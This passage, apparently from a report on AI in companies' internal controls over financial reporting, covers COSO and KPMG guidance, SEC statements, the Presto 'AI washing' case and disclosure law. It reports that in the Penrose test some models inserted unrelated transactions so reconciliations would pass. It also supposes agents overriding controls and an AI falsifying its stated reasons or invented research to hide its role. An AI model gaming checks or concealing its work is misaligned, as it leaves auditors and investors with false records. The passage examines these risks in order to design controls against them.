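| Carries out multi-step tasks as an agent | Gathers the quarter's balances, reconciles them and sends the exceptions to staff |
| Makes judgments and forecasts | Estimates future warranty repairs, or recommends an acquisition |
| Monitors activity | Flags unusual ledger entries |
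| Finds and summarizes information | Summarizes a new accounting rule |
| Works with a person through a chat window | Helps an accountant write a memo |

The fifth row is unusual because it puts the warranty estimate, which is within ICFR, beside the $300 million acquisition, which isn't. COSO includes both because its guidance covers operations and legal compliance as well as accounts. COSO notes that AI forecasts often feed into strategic decisions, and wants qualified people to review any that matter. A company that followed the guidance in all these areas would therefore keep records about the AI's business decisions that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't require.

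### The six steps

COSO lays out the work as a cycle:

1. Set up a committee from legal, compliance, technology, risk and the business units to approve important uses of AI, and record who is responsible for what.
2. List every use of AI in the company, including planned uses, and search for any that nobody approved.
3. Assess what could go wrong with each use under the framework's five components.
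4. Choose controls for the significant risks, and decide how to measure whether they work.
5. Put the controls into operation, train the staff, and tell them about the AI's limits.
6. Monitor the results, test the AI again after updates, and report important changes to the committee.

Then the company goes back to the first step.

The list in the second step would be the most useful document for anyone trying to find out who runs the company. COSO's sample entry, for an AI that reads invoices, gives the team that owns the tool, its purpose, the documents it reads, the model behind it, where it runs, and how critical it is. If the example company filled in its list honestly, one entry would describe an AI that chooses acquisitions, a plainer statement than any certificate under the Act contains. But the list is internal, and an auditor testing ICFR has reason to read only the entries that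 are relevant to the accounts.

### Owners, approvals and changes

COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner who answers for its purpose, risks and controls, and who has the authority to change it. It also recommends a chart of who is responsible for the AI's instructions and for the data it uses. This is a sensible way to keep the accountants and the technology department from each assuming that the other checks the AI.

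COSO wants more human checking where an error would do more harm. In its example, an agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry by itself only if no policy exception applies and its confidence in the match exceeds a threshold the company has tested. It sends everything else to a person, with enough context to judge it. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then samples the new entries to see whether accuracy has suffered.

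Whoever sets that threshold decides how many matches people see. Suppose the example company's agent handles 50,000 matches a month and sends 5,000 of them to five clerks. The company lowers the threshold, the agent sends only 1,000, and four clerks move to other jobs. Everyone follows the procedure and the samples come back clean, but people now look at 2 percent of the matches instead of 10 percent. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated posting, and a log of threshold changes would at least let an auditor see how far the threshold had moved.

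COSO treats the AI's instructions, thresholds and data connections as settings that need a version history, an approval for each change, and a way to undo it. An employee who adds "prefer the lower end of the range" to an instruction could move an estimate by millions without changing any code. Where the AI affects something significant, the company should keep enough records to reconstruct what happened, such as the prompts (the instructions and questions the AI received), its outputs, and the model's version and settings.

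A proper change log partly solves a problem in the audit rules, which let an auditor rely on an old test of an automated control that hasn't changed. The auditor can use the log to see when an old test has expired. If the supplier updates the model every two months, a test is good for two months at most. COSO suggests testing a new version alongside the old one before relying on it. In one of its illustrations, a supplier's update makes an AI worse at reading scanned contracts, and the legal team goes back to the previous version within 24 hours. A company that rents its AI over the internet may not be able to do this unless it has negotiated the right to.

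### When management relies on the AI

COSO's definition of reliance comes closest to distinguishing nominal approval from real review. Under this definition, management relies on an AI when it uses the AI's output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting works.

Suppose an AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents. A manager relies on the AI if she approves the entries after looking only at its output, but not if she repeats the matching herself for all or a sample of the entries. If she relies on it, the company should document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

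A company whose managers approve whatever the AI proposes must therefore document more than one whose managers check for themselves. That seems right. The definition doesn't forbid reliance, so it wouldn't lead an auditor to object to an AI that works well and has good records. It concerns evidence for controls, so a manager who redid all the matching would fall outside it even if the AI had chosen every supplier.

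COSO's suggested measurements are of mixed value for spotting approval in name only. For judgments and forecasts, one measurement is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, which could be 100 percent at a company where nobody reads anything. For automated transactions, COSO suggests tracking how often staff override or reverse the AI's work, and for summaries, how many need correction during review. These figures aren't conclusive, because a good AI needs few corrections, but it is suspicious if a reviewer never corrects a mediocre one.

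### Access rights and separate duties

An AI that can pay a supplier raises different concerns from one that can only draft a memo. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), a short paper by the audit firm for companies, covers agents that act in a company's systems, especially several agents working together. Its example is the three-way match, in which a company compares the purchase order, the goods received and the supplier's invoice before paying. A coordinating agent assigns the matching to one agent, research into discrepancies to a second and messages to the supplier to a third, then sends the result for final approval.

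KPMG recommends that companies treat agents as they treat staff with special privileges in the computer system. Each agent should have only the access its task requires, which security specialists call least privilege. An agent that estimates warranty costs, for instance, needs to read the repair records but not to edit them. Its actions should also be traceable, and people should be able to step in or shut it down.

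KPMG also asks whether each agent has its own user ID or runs under a shared account. If ten agents at the example company post entries as "Finance Automation", the ledger won't show which one made each entry, and it may take days to trace an error to its source.

Separation of duties is harder to preserve because a system of agents can combine ordering the goods, approving the payment and recording it in one process. If the company gave each agent its own login and permissions, a report on access rights would show no problem. But KPMG warns that if the agents all run on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once, whereas people on a team check each other to some extent because they see things differently.

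The arithmetic supports KPMG. Suppose staff or agents code 200,000 invoices a year and get 1 percent wrong, for 2,000 errors averaging $6,000 each. If the errors are independent and as likely to raise profit as to lower it, most cancel out, and the net effect is typically around $270,000. If they have a common cause, such as a model that tends to mistake repairs for new equipment, they all raise profit, by a total of $12 million. Only the $12 million effect exceeds the example company's $10 million materiality, although the error rate is the same in both cases.

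KPMG points out that an agent may also accept another agent's faulty output simply because validating it isn't part of its task. It suggests that the agent might then rationalize the mistake, though rationalization is the part of the fraud triangle that is hardest to apply to software. It also warns that agents that pursue their targets too narrowly could exploit loopholes or override controls. The PCAOB's fraud standard refers to override by management, so its wording doesn't quite cover override by an agent.

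COSO and KPMG both want human approval at important points. COSO also suggests comparing the results of independent models. That would help catch repairs that one model misclassifies as equipment, provided the second model doesn't make the same mistake.

### AI from outside suppliers

Most companies don't build their own AI. When a company hires an outside firm to process its payroll, it usually gets a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor examines the provider's controls that affect customers' accounts. According to KPMG, a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of AI agents. The provider may mention its agents only briefly, under general controls over its accounting system, and the customer may not be able to see how the provider governs the model.

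These reports also assume that customers operate some controls of their own. KPMG expects companies to depend more on such controls, often performed by people, as suppliers add AI. So a company can't turn on an agent inside its accounting software and leave the checking to the vendor. If the vendor rents its model from an AI developer, the company may need to look at that developer's controls too.

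Some vendors advertise certificates for responsible AI management. KPMG considers these certificates useful background, but they generally don't cover the specific points where a customer's accounts could go wrong. For example, a vendor with an excellent AI ethics policy could still supply an agent that misreads credit notes.

### One accrual, from draft to ledger

The example company's auditor found that an assistant controller was approving a $12 million warranty accrual she didn't understand, so the company hired a specialist to review it. Suppose the company also follows COSO's and KPMG's guidance exactly.

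In January the agent gathers sales and repair data. The company sold 400,000 appliances last year, all of a new design with little repair history. The agent assumes that 3 percent will need a warranty repair, as with the previous design, at an average cost of $1,000. It therefore estimates 12,000 repairs costing $12 million. The arithmetic is simple, but assuming that the new appliance will break as often as the old one is a judgment. If 6 percent break, the repairs will cost $24 million, and the company will have overstated its profit by $12 million.

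The amount is too large and too uncertain for automatic posting, so the system sends it and the agent's sources to the specialist. She approves it, and a separate posting agent records an expense and a matching liability in the ledger. Over the next year the company compares the estimate with the actual repair costs.

By then it should hold these records:

| Record | What it contains for this accrual | What it reveals about who made the judgment |
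|---|---|---|
| List of AI uses | The estimating agent, its purpose, owner, data and model | An AI drafts the warranty estimate |
| Change history | Instructions, thresholds, model updates and who approved each | The limits that people set for the agent |
| Log of the run | Prompts, repair data, sources, model version and output | The agent proposed the 3 percent |
| Review file | The specialist's approval, her evidence and any objections | Whether she formed a view of her own, if she wrote it down |
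| Ledger entry | Amount, time, the posting agent's ID and the approver | Software posted it and a person approved it |
| Later monitoring | Actual repairs, corrections and overrides | How good the estimates are, and how often people change them |

The log of the run is the strongest evidence that a machine made the judgment. If the 3 percent first appears in the agent's output at 9:02 and the specialist approves it unchanged at 9:06, an auditor can reasonably conclude that the agent chose the figure and she accepted it. The ledger alone would show the specialist's approval, with no sign that the agent had done the work.

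Even so, an auditor can't conclude from the log that she failed to think. She might have spent December talking to the engineers and decided on 3 percent before seeing that the agent agreed. Only her own file would show that. COSO recommends recording disagreement and contrary information, which gives a company a reason to ask her for more than a click. A sensible form would require her to enter her own estimate before the agent's figure appears. COSO doesn't go that far, but this step would be easy to add and would give the auditor two independent numbers to compare.

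The log is much less useful if the agent can alter it. COSO advises restricting access and keeping configuration separate from review, which suggests storing the log where the agent can't write to it. An agent that wanted to deceive the company could still put a false reason in its output, and the log would preserve it.

### Where the trail ends

The size of the accrual depends partly on the three-year warranty that each appliance carries. Suppose the warranty used to last two years, and the AI that sets prices extended it to win sales from a competitor. That was a much bigger decision than the choice of 3 percent. It may have brought in tens of millions of dollars in revenue, and it committed the company to another year of repairs on every appliance it sold.

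The decision appears in the records behind the accrual as one input, "warranty period, three years". The auditor will check it against the contract with customers. If the two match, the auditor has no reason to investigate further, because the accounts must reflect the promise no matter who made it. Nor does the auditor need to examine why the AI chose to buy the competitor for $300 million, because those reasons lie outside financial reporting.

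The company's own records can go further. COSO's second step covers the whole company, so the pricing AI should also have an owner, a change history and a log. A director, an internal auditor or a court could then trace the warranty decision back to the pricing AI, though the outside auditor had no reason to. But companies have the strongest incentive to keep good records where someone will inspect them, and section 404 requires inspection only of the controls over financial reporting. The example company could easily have detailed logs for a $12 million accrual and only a few emails about a $300 million acquisition.

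### How well AI keeps books

Relying on any of these records means assuming that someone would notice if the AI's figures were wrong, and an early test gives reason to doubt that. In July 2025 Penrose, an accounting-software start-up, published AccountingBench, in which several AI models tried to close a year of a real software company's books, one month at a time. Each month's work built on the entries the model had already made, as it would in a real finance department. Penrose compared the resulting account balances with those a human accountant had prepared.

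OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped before finishing a month. Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 4 stayed above 95 percent accuracy for the first several months. Then their mistakes accumulated. Grok's score fell sharply in the fifth month, and Claude's eventually dropped below 85 percent.

Ordinary reconciliations didn't reliably expose the errors because, Penrose reported, a model would sometimes bring in unrelated transactions to close the gap when a balance didn't match. The reconciliation then passed, but the books were less accurate than before. Human bookkeepers also insert figures to make totals agree, which accountants call plugs. A reconciliation is good evidence only if whoever performs it can't also change the entries, which is the old argument for separating those duties.

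The test covered one company, and Penrose sells software in this field. The models are also well over a year old, and newer ones are far more capable, so these scores shouldn't be used to estimate how often a current agent gets an account wrong. The plugs are harder to dismiss, because an agent with a target of clean reconciliations has the same reason to use plugs however capable it is. A more capable agent might choose transactions that look more plausible.

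COSO gives an invented example of an error that a different kind of check can catch. An AI records expected expenses based on the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI fails to record that month's expense. Matching invoices to the ledger wouldn't reveal the error, because no invoice is missing from the ledger. An accountant catches it at the end of the month by noticing that expenses are lower than they should be. The lesson is sound, but an invented example doesn't show how often accountants would notice such errors. At the example company, an accountant would probably notice a missing monthly expense of $2 million but might overlook one of $20,000.

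A company can run its own version of the Penrose test. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff and one of COSO's five sponsors, released a framework for AI in ICFR on June 25, 2026. FEI (2026) recommends testing an AI on data whose right answers the company already knows. It also suggests human review at important points, comparison with a second model, and statistical monitoring for anomalies. The example company could have an agent close the books for 2024, without letting it look up the audited accounts, and then compare its results with those accounts. The test should cover the whole year, because stopping Penrose's test after three months would have given a misleadingly good impression.

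### The SEC's chief accountant: the principles still hold

On December 3, 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting: The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" means any AI, including modest systems. Earlier that year, President Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term in official communications (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026).

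Hohl argues that management remains responsible for the accounts and the controls, whatever tools it uses, and can't pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. The Chinese business outlet 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026) reports that he wants companies to govern AI through their existing internal-control frameworks. He acknowledges that AI can be opaque, unpredictable and able to act on its own, which may lead to errors or fraud. But he argues that reliable reporting still depends on human accountability, governance, internal control and professional judgment.

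A Turkish report, *SEC Baş Muhasebecilik Ofisi, yapay zekada insan sorumluluğunu vurguladı*, adds that companies so far use AI mainly to research accounting questions and review documents. Some have begun to use it for closing the books, combining subsidiaries' accounts and internal control. Hohl's office insists that a human must always be responsible for the numbers.

It is less clear what the human has to do there. Hohl wants more human review where a company hasn't established that an AI is reliable, but he doesn't require a person to check every output. As evidence of reliability builds up, the company may check fewer outputs as they are produced, provided people still oversee the AI's design, use, results and monitoring. He calls excessive reliance on AI a failure of human accountability, which leaves open how much reliance is excessive.

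On that account, the example company could let its AI draft every estimate and could send a large share of them straight to the ledger. The humans would answer for the system without having to make each judgment themselves. Hohl is firm that humans are responsible but fairly permissive about who decides, which leaves room for approval in name only.

His office reached this position gradually. In June 2025 Anita Doutt, a member of its staff, called the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). That December Hohl (2025) wrote in *Statement In Connection With The 2025 AICPA Conference* that the office wanted to identify where existing standards might need to evolve. By June 2026 the staff were considering reminders about the appropriate use of AI and had decided against detailed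 rules for the time being because the technology was changing too quickly. Soyoung Ho noted in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that companies and auditors had been using AI largely without new requirements.

### Whether the rules presume human judgment

Critics reply that the old principles assume people fill roles they may no longer fill. Li's preprint makes this argument about designing, operating and monitoring a control. The audit standard relies on a similar assumption, since an auditor must consider whether the person performing a control has the competence and authority to do it well. If an agent performs the control, there is no person whose qualifications the auditor can assess.

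COSO partly concedes the critics' point by suggesting that the definition of a control failure may have to change, because an AI that works as intended will still make some mistakes. Companies might replace a simple pass or fail with acceptable ranges for measures such as accuracy, bias and security. For example, a company that allows an agent to miscode up to 1 percent of invoices would have to decide whether the control worked if the agent miscoded 0.8 percent.

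Existing law can handle that question better than the critics say. The test for a material weakness is the same whether a person or an agent made the mistake. For the 2,000 miscoded invoices, the auditor would ask whether the errors could add up to $10 million in the same direction. FEI's known-answer tests can replace an interview about competence, and they are arguably better evidence than a résumé.

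FEI's approach is in tension, though, with Doutt's wish to retrace an algorithm's steps. FEI recommends that companies check whether an AI's answers are right, rather than audit its inner workings. This is clearly good enough for invoices, because there are thousands of them and each has a right answer. But the new appliance's failure rate is a single figure that won't be known for three years. An auditor who can neither check the result nor follow the reasoning has to rely on the human reviewer's judgment.

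Human judgment may also make the accounts worse. Suppose the agent's warranty estimates have missed by an average of $1 million and the specialist's own estimates by $3 million. When she overrules the agent, she will usually move the figure further from the truth. A rule requiring her to use her own judgment would then make the accounts less accurate, but her signature would mean nothing if she only had to approve the agent's figure. The best defense of her job is that she can catch rare, large failures, such as a month of missing repair data, even if she can't improve the typical estimate. She would need to see the raw data to do that, and the company would need to test whether she catches such failures.

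Hohl's principles don't rule out any of this. They give companies a person to blame and a general duty to be careful. Companies must still work out for themselves what careful review means when the reviewer is worse at the task than the AI agent she reviews.

### The PCAOB and the auditors' own AI

In November 2025 Christina Ho, a member of the PCAOB, said that the board had fallen behind on AI and that audit firms needed clear guidance on how to validate models, document their use and control quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Investors have since encouraged the board to keep considering whether to issue guidance or change its auditing standards, as both audit firms and the companies they audit use more AI.

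The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, sounds more relaxed. According to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026), he thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job. His comments, like Christina Ho's, are mainly about auditors' use of AI. An auditor's AI could read every entry in the example company's ledger, where a human team might read sixty, and it would probably find a crude plug quickly.

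The auditor's software would be less helpful if it ran on the same model as the company's agent. If the agent accepted an assumption such as a 3 percent failure rate for a design nobody has tested for long, the auditor's software might accept it for the same reason. Hohl said in 2025 that AI was putting auditors' independence under pressure and that his office was exploring whether the independence rules needed an update. Those rules deal largely with relationships that could influence an auditor, such as owning a client's shares. An audit firm could have no such ties to the example company and still rely on a model from the same supplier.

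## Presto Automation: a public company that misreported what its AI did

Presto Automation sold restaurants an AI system that took orders at drive-throughs. It told investors that the system eliminated human order taking, while workers in the Philippines and India were typing in the vast majority of the orders. Internal records of the kind COSO recommends might have shown this, but they stay inside a company, and investors mostly know what the company chooses to tell them. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025. *SEC Enforcement Announces First "AI Washing" Case Against a Public Company* (2025), a legal blog post, describes the case as probably the first against a public company for "AI washing", or exaggerating what one's AI does.

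### What Presto said and what was true

Presto, based in California, originally made tablets that let diners pay at the table. In November 2021 it agreed to merge with Ventoux, a listed shell company set up to buy a private business and take it public. Tablets still brought in most of Presto's revenue, but the company played them down and promoted its new product, Presto Voice. The merger closed in September 2022, and Presto's shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Presto received about $50 million from a share sale tied to the merger and raised another $9.5 million in May 2023.

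The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the order that settled the case, found that Presto misled investors throughout this period.

| What Presto told investors | When | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Presto Voice ran on Presto's own technology | November 2021 to September 2022 | Another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated the technology in every unit in commercial use |
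| Presto Voice eliminated human order taking | October 2022 to May 2023 | In the original version of Presto's own technology, a person entered every order |
| Presto Voice completed 95 percent or more of orders automatically | January 2022 to January 2023 | The rate counted orders that the restaurant's staff didn't have to step in on, whatever other people did |

In that original version, software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to an agent overseas. The agent entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. The system couldn't process an order without the agent. In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants, where people still entered about 70 percent of the orders.

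Suppose a restaurant with the original version took 100 orders and its staff stepped in on five. Overseas agents would have typed in all 100, and Presto would have reported a "non-intervention" rate of 95 percent. The figure was misleading mostly because Presto counted interventions by restaurant staff but not the agents' work. Even by Presto's definition, the average for its own technology turned out to be 85 percent.

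Presto's executives knew how the system worked. In October 2022 one of them warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". Several others raised similar concerns, so, as at WorldCom, many people inside the company understood the problem before anyone outside did.

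### How the facts came out

Presto started correcting its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. The order doesn't state what prompted the investigation. In its annual report of October 11, 2023, Presto named Hi Auto and disclosed that human agents entered and corrected orders. In a November 17 filing, it added that more than 70 percent of orders needed an agent. In a December 14 filing, it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that at most of the others, people were involved in every order.

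A stock analyst who covered Presto didn't know how much of the work people did until reading the November filing. This is good evidence that the earlier statements misled careful readers, and the SEC cited it to show that the facts were material.

The order found that Presto violated four provisions:

- Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which forbids raising money through false or misleading statements about material facts. The SEC has to prove only negligence.
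- Section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires public companies to file reports with the SEC.
- Rule 13a-11, which covers current reports on Form 8-K.
- Rule 13a-15(a), which requires disclosure controls, the procedures for getting reportable information to management and into the company's filings.

The SEC's finding on disclosure controls bears most directly on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to the SEC, from September 2022 to December 2024 Presto had no established process for drafting, reviewing or approving its periodic and current reports, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. The rules required its two principal officers to certify the October 2023 annual report, using a prescribed form which states that they have designed disclosure controls or had others design them. If they signed that form, they vouched for controls that, according to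 the SEC's findings, didn't exist. The order was against the company alone and doesn't mention the certificates.

The certificates also didn't cover most of what Presto got wrong. Officers certify only annual and quarterly reports, and the false statements the SEC identified were in registration statements, press releases and investor presentations. The SEC didn't allege an error in the accounts either, so an auditor of ICFR would have had little reason to check how many orders the software handled by itself.

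Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to commit further violations but didn't fine it, after considering its poor finances, cooperation and corrections. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024. Presto had also sold its assets that December to a venture capital group, which kept the business going privately (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*).

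### Overstating and understating what a machine does

Presto's case is only a partial guide to a company that an AI runs. Presto exaggerated a machine's role in taking food orders, whereas the example company would be understating a machine's role in choosing its prices, suppliers and acquisitions. The SEC also had no complaint about who managed Presto.

A machine is also easier to hide than a workforce. Presto had to hire, train and supervise its human agents, which meant that many people knew about them. An AI that chooses acquisitions might appear in the accounts as a software subscription, and only a few executives would see how often they followed its advice.

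But Section 17(a)(2), which Presto violated, would also apply to a company that raised money by claiming that people did work its software was doing. How a company divides work between people and machines can become a securities matter once the company makes material claims about it.

Under nominal approval, the example company could make a claim similar to Presto's 95 percent by announcing that its executives approve 100 percent of acquisitions. That would be accurate, but many investors would take it to mean that the executives had weighed each deal. The figure would leave out how the executives reached their decisions, much as Presto counted the humans who didn't intervene and left out the ones who did the work. A court might be less sympathetic to the example company's investors, though, since most people know that executives approve many things they didn't think of.

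Presto's statements about Hi Auto are a closer parallel to the example company. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank asked Presto whether it could keep serving its largest customer if Hi Auto stopped working with it. An investor could similarly ask the example company whether it could still set prices if the AI's developer withdrew the model. If the company had called a rented system "our technology", the Presto order would be directly relevant. Materiality would also be easier to show than in an argument about who really runs the company, because losing the system could reduce next quarter's revenue.

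### When silence misleads

If the example company makes no claims about AI, whether it has done anything wrong depends first on whether the AI's role is material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's investment decision. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins restated this test in March 2026, according to Mondaq's summary of his remarks.

An AI that picks a $300 million acquisition very probably passes that test, while one that only chooses the office stationery obviously fails. Investors pay close attention to who runs a company, and the SEC requires a company to announce a chief executive's departure within four business days. No comparable rule applies if the chief executive stays and an AI takes over her decisions. Even shareholders who care mainly about results would probably care whether an AI was producing them if it had a short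 record and a flaw in it could affect prices, purchasing and acquisitions all at once.

But a company can keep quiet about a material fact without committing fraud. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with close to 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent, effective by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that fuel had declined, and its shares fell 41 percent.

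Moab Partners, a shareholder, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids false statements and omissions that make other statements misleading. Moab argued that Macquarie had to disclose the cap because of Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose besides their accounts. Item 303 covers known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect revenue or income.

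The Supreme Court unanimously held that this wasn't enough. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths, which the court described as "representations that state the truth only so far as it goes". It doesn't cover pure omissions, where a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning. That holds even if another rule required the company to speak.

Here is how the distinction might apply if the example company's executives approve whatever the AI proposes:

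| What the annual report says about acquisitions | Likely position under Rule 10b-5(b) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the company chooses them | A pure omission, so shareholders have no claim |
| "We take a disciplined approach" | Probably too vague for a claim |
| "Our executives approve every acquisition" | True, but arguably a half-truth |
| "Our executives find and select each target" | False |

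A company that wants to hide an AI's role is safest if it writes as little as possible, and a cautious lawyer would delete the last two sentences in the table. Presto got into trouble because it was promoting its AI to investors and had to keep describing it, which a company hiding its AI would not need to do.

The SEC can still enforce Item 303, and section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over a registration statement that leaves out a required fact. Both apply only if some rule requires the disclosure. Item 303 might require the example company to discuss the risk of losing its AI supplier, if managers knew the loss was reasonably likely to happen and to hurt revenue. But Item 303 is hard to read as requiring the company to say that an AI chose the competitor.

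### The advisory committee's recommendation

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend new guidance on AI that would fill part of this gap (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025). The recommendation doesn't bind the SEC.

Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out what companies would have to do:

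1. Define what they mean by "artificial intelligence". They could write their own definition or adopt an existing one.
2. Disclose how the board oversees the use of AI, if it does.
3. Report how they are using AI, if that is material, and its effects on internal operations and, separately, on matters that affect consumers.

Disclosures about internal operations would cover AI's effects on the workforce, financial reporting, governance and cybersecurity. One consumer example is an airline that explains how AI influences its pricing, which is quite close to what the example company's AI does. The committee wanted to add these disclosures to existing items, including Item 303, and to give companies up to a year to prepare.

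The committee cited figures showing that 60 percent of S&P 500 companies viewed AI as a material risk, but only 40 percent provided AI-related disclosures and 15 percent disclosed board oversight of AI. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 100 of the companies considered AI a material risk and disclosed nothing about it. However, the figures may count different things and may be out of date. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) reports that the draft recommendation drew partly on a 2024 study by Deloitte and the University of Southern California.

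The two committee members who voted against the AI disclosure recommendations cited the extra procedural burden and the SEC's stated aim of reducing disclosure, according to Shibolet's *SEC IAC Approves AI Disclosure Recommendations*. The SEC's chairman sided with them. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) argued that existing rules already let investors learn how AI affects a company's results, risks and business model, because those rules are based on materiality. He urged the SEC to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'". He has held that position since, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, with materiality as the only standard.

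Atkins has a reasonable point. A rule about AI would soon need updating, and companies tend to answer checklists with standard, lawyer-approved paragraphs. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because the committee would require companies to report only material uses of AI.

His position is weak because the company decides what is material. Presto's executives wrote that they worried their figures would mislead people, but the company didn't change the figures until the SEC stepped in. Macquarie makes this worse because, under many of the rules, only the SEC can act against a company that wrongly decides to say nothing. A specific question would change that indirectly. Ignoring it would still be a pure omission, but most companies would answer, and shareholders could sue if that statement were false or left out something critical.

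### What the recommended disclosures would reveal

The recommendation would help most when a company openly delegates decisions to an AI. If the example company's board had handed acquisitions to an AI, it would be hard to argue that this use was immaterial, so the company would have to report it. If the company dropped the disclosure the next year without changing the arrangement, it would violate the new guidance as the committee envisaged it. Neither the certificate nor the control audit would achieve that. Investors would also learn which directors, if any, were supposed to oversee the AI.

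Under nominal approval, they would learn that the company used AI, but probably not that the AI was making the decisions. The company could write that AI "supports" its acquisitions team, that executives approve every deal, and that a board committee oversees the technology. Real disclosures about oversight can include little detail on this point. For example, Meta has said that its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees product compliance, including in AI, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026). That identifies the responsible directors but not what the AI decides.

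Figures would be more informative, such as how many of the AI's proposals executives rejected or changed, and how long they spent on each. The committee didn't ask for these. Presto's experience suggests that the SEC would have to define them precisely. Otherwise, a company could report a respectable rejection rate because a manager sent back forty stationery orders, even if nobody questioned its nine acquisitions.

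The recommendation would fail almost entirely if the AI concealed what it was doing. The officers can disclose only what they know, so their description of the AI would be wrong. They might report truthfully that it does market research for the acquisitions team, without knowing that it had invented the research. If the AI also drafted the disclosure, probably nobody would correct it.

### Enforcement in late 2026

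The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). On August 26, the SEC settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that ran a marketplace for AI models, and its former chief executive. The SEC alleged that the marketplace was never commercially viable and that the company's customer waitlist didn't exist. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from investors, according to Perera's *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering* (2026).

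On September 29 the SEC announced cases against the operators of two supposed trading services, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Cryptoaiml advertised its AI trading signals as 98 percent accurate, but the SEC alleged that it made no trades. The SEC also alleged that the AI trading bots TSAI Pro rented out didn't exist. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in the schemes.

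In all three cases, as in Presto's, the SEC accused someone of claiming too much. The agency has also been bringing fewer cases of every kind. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 30. The agency's leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases.

David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director since May, has shown some interest in companies that disclose too little. He told Reuters in an October interview, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and would act where they failed to give investors accurate information about material matters. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that his lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI, which could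 in principle include the example company.

But his immediate concern seems to be money. He was interviewed during a sell-off in technology shares, when investors were worried about the cost of AI and about circular deals, such as a chipmaker investing in an AI developer that then buys its chips. National Law Review (2026) concludes that the main question now is whether companies give investors enough accurate information about their AI spending and its likely returns, more than whether they exaggerate their use of AI. An AI that quietly chose a profitable company's acquisitions would fit neither concern very well.

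## The SEC's 2026 proposal to exempt most companies from the control audit

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to stop requiring auditor attestation of internal controls at companies with less than $2 billion of publicly held shares and to exempt every newly listed company for five years. The example company, whose publicly held shares are worth $1.5 billion, would no longer need a control audit. The proposal came five months after the SEC's advisory committee recommended more disclosure about AI.

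### Which companies need the audit now

The rules depend on a company's public float, which is the market value of the shares not held by insiders and other affiliates. Most companies need auditor attestation once their float reaches $75 million and they have been filing reports with the SEC for a year. A company with revenue under $100 million doesn't need it until its float reaches $700 million. Newly listed companies can qualify as "emerging growth companies", which are exempt for up to five years. They lose that status early if they grow too large, for example by reaching $1.235 billion in annual revenue.

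The Act required control audits for almost every reporting company, but the SEC kept postponing the requirement for the smallest ones until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Congress also exempted emerging growth companies in 2012, and the SEC exempted companies with low revenue in 2020.

The SEC would replace all this with a simpler test:

| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
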